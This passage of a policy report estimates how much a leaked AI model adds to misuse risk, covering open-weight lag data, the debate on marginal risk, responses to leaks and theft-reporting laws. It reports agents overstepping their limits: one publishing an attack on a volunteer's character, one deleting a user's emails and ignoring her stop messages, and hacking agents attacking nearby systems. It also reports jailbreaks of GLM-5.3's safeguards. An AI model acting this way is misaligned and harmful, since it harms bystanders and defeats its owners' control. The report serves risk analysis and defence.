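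The cost of computing power also limits how many agents outsiders can run. If 80 agents fit on a $40-an-hour server, running 1,200 for a week would take 15 servers and cost about $100,000. The actual cost could be much higher, because the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion used an exceptional amount of reasoning. A ransomware gang could afford that, but a hobbyist would be more likely to run one or a few agents.

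Outsiders usually have weaker models too, though this protection is temporary. OpenAI expects that open-weight models will soon be able to do what its agents did. AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best models in hacking. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best models of July 2026 sometime between November 2026 and February 2027.

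Outsiders may run a model without safeguards that its developers now consider essential. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that it uses for ChatGPT, its model's tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell by a factor of more than 100. Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't get that software. They can still write sensible instructions, limit an agent's permissions and run it on a machine with no stored passwords or internet access, all of which takes little effort. But the people who most need these precautions are the least likely to know about them or bother to take them.

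Accidents with hobbyists' agents have already happened on a small scale. In February 2026 an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular free charting program, and a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code. The agent looked him up and published an article attacking his character. Its anonymous owner later came forward and denied telling it to write the article. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that gives a model access to its owner's accounts and lets it work unattended.

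Expertise doesn't always prevent these accidents. In the same month, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. When the record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary that left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting her emails, ignored the messages she sent from her phone, and stopped only when she ran to the computer. These agents generally used hosted models, so the cases are evidence about careless operation, not about open weights in particular.

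Malicious fine-tuning could make accidents more likely during a criminal's own experiments. The Claude models that broke into real organisations still had their safety training, and one of them stopped because of what it noticed. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack. Training a model never to refuse its owner might remove this restraint too. That is a reasonable guess, but the reports on these incidents include no test of it.

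Outsiders would also be slower to notice an accident. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August, and two of the three organisations in its July report had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them. A hobbyist has no security team and probably doesn't keep full records. If the agent runs on a local model, no provider has records either, so the victim may never learn who was responsible.

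The number of accidents depends on how many operators there are as well as the risk each one runs. Suppose 100,000 people leave agents unattended on their own computers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of causing an accident that harms a stranger. Together they would cause about ten accidents a month. Most would probably resemble the false police tip or the article about Shambaugh more than the Hugging Face intrusion, which required a very capable model, a lot of computing power and a task that invited an attack. For now, a criminal gang testing its own hacking agents is the non-state actor most likely to have all three.

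## How much a leak adds to the risk, and what still limits the harm

A leaked model adds to the number of attacks only if it helps people succeed who would otherwise have failed or not tried. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

added successes per year = people with intent × share who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

An attacker's chance of success without the leak is their chance with everything else they can get, including search engines and open-weight models. As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, 1 per cent of them try each year, and a leaked model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. The leak then adds 1,000 × 1% × (3% − 1%) = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years on average.

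The leak stops adding to the risk once anyone can download an equally good open-weight model. If the leak raises the rate of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, and such a model appears eight months later, the leak adds 0.2 × 8/12, or about 0.13 successful attacks in total, which is roughly a one in eight chance of an extra attack. Attackers then continue to succeed 0.3 times a year, but they would have reached that rate without the leak.

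The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the invented example | Added successes before open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Open-weight models improve steadily over the eight months, not all at once at the end | 0.07 |
| Only one in ten of those who try can get and run the leaked model | 0.01 |
| The leaked model raises the chance of success to 11 per cent | 0.67 |
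| The leak also doubles the share who try, from 1 to 2 per cent | 0.33 |

The formula doesn't apply to the last row because it assumes that the same people try with or without the leak. With the leak, 20 people try and 3 per cent succeed, which gives 0.6 successes a year. Without it, 10 try and 1 per cent succeed, which gives 0.1. The leak therefore adds 0.5 successes a year, or 0.33 over eight months. A leak can increase the number of people who try because a chatbot can encourage an attacker as well as inform one, as when a chatbot encouraged the man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle.

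The formula also counts every success equally, but a model could cause more deaths without adding any successes, by making an attack that would have succeeded anyway much larger. Attackers learn from one another, so one success can raise the next attacker's chances, with or without the model. A leak also gives defenders less time to prepare, which may let other attackers succeed.

An eight-month lead matters little for attacks that take years to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for years, whereas a ransomware gang could use a better model the same week. Most of the inputs are also unknown. Even the laboratory trial described earlier could not precisely measure the last term, the difference in the chance of success.

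### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

How long a leaked model's advantage lasts is the easiest part of the estimate to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete. For hacking, estimates come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and from two rounds of AISI tests, the second reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

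| Source and date | Ability | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
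| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Gap "broadly held"; Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to a closed model from June |

In the invented example, the leak would add 0.05 successes if the lag were three months and 0.12 if it were seven.

The lag changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had come out. The large open-weight models that Raschka lists were mostly two to six months behind at release.

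A lag in months also implies a difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A model 4.4 months behind is therefore 0.8 of a doubling behind, which means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long. When the best closed model can handle tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also finds that the task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but the comparisons in the table give little sign of that so far.

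Open-weight models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on them. An attacker's real target is more like a private test, because the model is unlikely to have been trained or tuned on it.

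The estimated delays for hacking are mostly longer than the general ones, which fits the pattern, but the models available for download have become much more capable. In AISI's latest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which have stronger security than the older ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so it took about five months for a comparable model to become available for download. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

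No similar estimate exists for help with biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other abilities. The closest evidence is Reflection AI's test on human pathogens, described earlier. If the questions in that test were comparable to those in the mid-2025 trial, the lag on that test is well under a year and a half.

These estimates cover publicly available models, but a thief might steal one before its release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief took a model three months before its release, and open-weight models usually caught up four months after a release, the thief would have a seven-month lead.

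The harm from a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of open-weight models, as well as how long it stays ahead. AISI describes the improvement in hacking that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it has seen. A theft just after such a jump would give an attacker much more hacking ability than a theft just before it, even if open-weight models took equally long to catch up in both cases.

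### The dispute over marginal risk

People who agree on these figures still disagree about how to act on them, mainly about whether developers should publish weights. That disagreement also affects how seriously to take a leak.

Kapoor and colleagues asked in 2024 for evidence of marginal risk. They proposed that anyone assessing a threat should:

1. say exactly what the threat is;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models;
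3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainty.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, found many incomplete, and concluded that the research was too thin to establish how much risk open models added.

The US government took a similar position that July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments, found that there was not enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risk grew. NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which was that evidence of a serious risk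 might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model.

That weakness is central to the case for more caution. Bengio and colleagues stress that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards far more easily than a hosted model's, and that nobody can recall the weights. Publishing a model too early is therefore irreversible, unlike a government restriction imposed too early. They also note that several releases can together add a great deal of risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

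Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the same point about their own release, gpt-oss. They judged that it added little to the risk from existing models, but warned that a series of releases could take open-weight models to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". In the invented example, if ten releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, each would add only 0.02 successes a year, which would be easy to dismiss. Together they would raise the chance from 1 to 3 per cent and add 0.2 successes a year, as much as the leak did. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could approve all ten. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the total risk as well as what each release adds.

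In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a middle course in which a model's openness depends on how well its developer has shown that it is safe. Harmless models could be fully open, while developers would withhold more dangerous ones or restrict access to them. This reverses the burden of proof favored by Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA, who wanted evidence of added risk before the government restricted a model. Özcan and colleagues would require evidence that the risks are manageable before a developer publishes one. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since models' abilities are growing quickly.

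Waiting for evidence of harm is more reasonable when the harm would come gradually and leave time to respond. Governments can learn from early cases of fraud or ordinary hacking, for example. The argument for requiring proof of safety in advance is much stronger for a weapon that could kill thousands, because the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. But nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would help someone build such a weapon, so a strict demand for proof could block almost any capable model.

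The benefits of open weights are easier to see. Tse and colleagues list several safety benefits: outside researchers can check a developer's claims, study how the model works inside, and attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. Security teams that can run a model themselves also depend less on a few companies. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research, and notes that a provider can't change or withdraw one that people rely on. Mozilla gives examples outside safety, including a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a phone without a signal.

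Theft brings hardly any of these benefits. A hospital or university couldn't lawfully build on a stolen model, and a gang that kept the weights to itself would give outside researchers nothing to study. A person can therefore consistently support publishing open weights and want closed weights kept very secure. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief has none of the legal, commercial or reputational reasons a developer has to deploy a model carefully.

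### GLM-5.3 and the American debate

The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders.

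They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own weights. The comparison of safeguards also matters less than it seems, because users can train refusals away. The finding about GLM-5.3's abilities is more important, and researchers outside Anthropic support it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

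The attacks relied on the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix in its public code and users receiving the update. GLM-5.3 read the fixes, identified the flaws they repaired and wrote attacks on the versions that people were still using. These attacks could have stolen a user's files and saved passwords as soon as the user opened a malicious page. Under the marginal-risk approach, GLM-5.3's ability to do this also reduces the risk that a leak would add, because a gang that can already carry out such attacks with a free model gains less from a stolen one.

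In the summer of 2026, the US government considered restricting open-weight models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported in early August that the government was weighing a ban, just after Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and a major American laboratory had returned to publishing weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, welcomed the outcome.

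An American ban on publishing weights would probably have done little to hinder criminals in the short run, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Ergo 323, so attackers who lost Ergo would still have a model that does better on general tests. A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey the law, including security teams. A supporter of restrictions could reply that American companies have stronger models than any Chinese laboratory has published, and that a ban would stop them from publishing those later. That is a better argument for limits on the most dangerous future models than for a general ban on open weights.

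### What anyone can do once copies exist

Developers, companies and governments can respond to leaked weights in several ways, most of which work better against openly shared copies than against a copy that one group keeps to itself.

| Response | Copies shared online | A private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the source by watermark | May identify the recipient who leaked the file | Achieves nothing until someone gets hold of the copy |
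| Removing hosted copies | Makes the model harder for casual users to find | Achieves nothing |
| Checks by cloud providers | Can deter or delay people who need to rent a server | The same, but nothing if the holder owns suitable hardware |
| Warning and equipping defenders | Reduces the harm, whoever has the model | The same |
| Prosecution | May deter people who share it under their own names | Can lead police to seize the copy, if they know who has it |

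A developer that shares weights with customers can watermark them by giving each customer a slightly different copy and recording who received which. Ten small changes, each either present or absent, can distinguish 1,024 copies. If a copy appears online, the developer can compare it with its records. Compression and further training can blur the marks, and customers who compare their copies may be able to find them. If a thief takes the original from the developer's own servers, it carries no customer's mark. Casper and colleagues list tracing open-weight models as an unsolved technical problem, partly because several people in different countries may have modified a model before it causes harm.

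**Removal.** Hosting sites can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so staff have to find altered versions in other ways. Bengio and colleagues still consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may give up if a model isn't on the usual websites. This could greatly reduce the number of attempts at misuse, though the people who persisted would probably be the most capable. Removal works best in the first hours, before many people have made copies. In the LLaMA case, Meta's requests came too late to stop the model from spreading.

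**Cloud checks.** A model with a trillion weights needs a server that few individuals own, so a cloud company is one of the last businesses that can refuse to help. It can verify customers' identities, reject stolen payment cards and look into suspicious accounts. But cloud companies generally don't inspect what customers run, and honest customers often rent servers to keep their data private. Identity checks also don't stop a gang that uses a victim's hijacked account. The checks also lose value over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, so after a year someone who wants the leaked model's abilities may no longer need a rented server.

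Preparing likely victims is the only response that works equally well against every copy of a leaked model, because it doesn't depend on finding the copies. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview shows how this can work before attackers have a comparable model. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A developer that discovered a theft could quickly offer the same model to the makers of widely used software, so that they could search for the flaws the thief was likely to find. It could also tell them what the model does well. Browser makers could shorten the patch gap by sending out updates sooner after publishing a fix.

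Other measures make attacks harder or limit the damage, and Bengio and colleagues divide them by purpose. For cyberattacks, extra login checks help keep intruders out, separating parts of a network stops them from spreading, and offline backups let a company recover without paying a ransom. For biological attacks, screening DNA orders makes the weapon harder to produce, while early detection and stockpiles of vaccines and medicines limit an outbreak. Many of these measures are old and would be useful even without AI. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well they work against attackers who use AI, and spending on them is small. AISI's grants for such projects total up to £4 million.

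**Prosecution.** Under American federal law, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that prosecutors can use these laws against an insider at an AI company. The laws are less useful against an anonymous gang in a country that won't extradite its members. It is also unclear how they would apply to someone who downloads weights already widely available online, because information can stop being a trade secret once it is public. Prosecution is the only response in the table that might take a private copy away from its holder, but police may not be able to tell whether the holder has already shared it.

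### What developers have to report after a theft

Defenders can prepare for a particular stolen model only if they know about the theft. Two American states have passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but neither requires a developer to report every theft of weights.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Unauthorised access to the weights, or copying them, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft could also lead to a report if someone used the model in a catastrophe the law describes, such as certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

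The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered the theft of weights even if nobody was hurt, provided that the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The state then amended the law to closely follow California's narrower definition.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Does theft alone count? | No; it has to result in death or bodily injury | No; it has to result in death or bodily injury |
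| Deadline for the report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California has a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

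Suppose a gang copies a model's weights in March and the developer finds out a week later. If nobody has been hurt, the incident rules in both states don't require the developer to tell anyone. If the gang's use of the model injures someone in September, the developer must report the incident after discovering it. By then, open-weight models may have caught up with the stolen one, and defenders will have lost the months when a warning would have helped them most. The developer may also never learn that the stolen model was involved.

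Other rules fill part of this gap. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine them for not following it, so a promise in the framework to report thefts would be enforceable. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must also tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, though they can leave out technical details.

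The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with theft more directly. Developers that sign it agree to report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights out of their systems, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt. Signing is voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.
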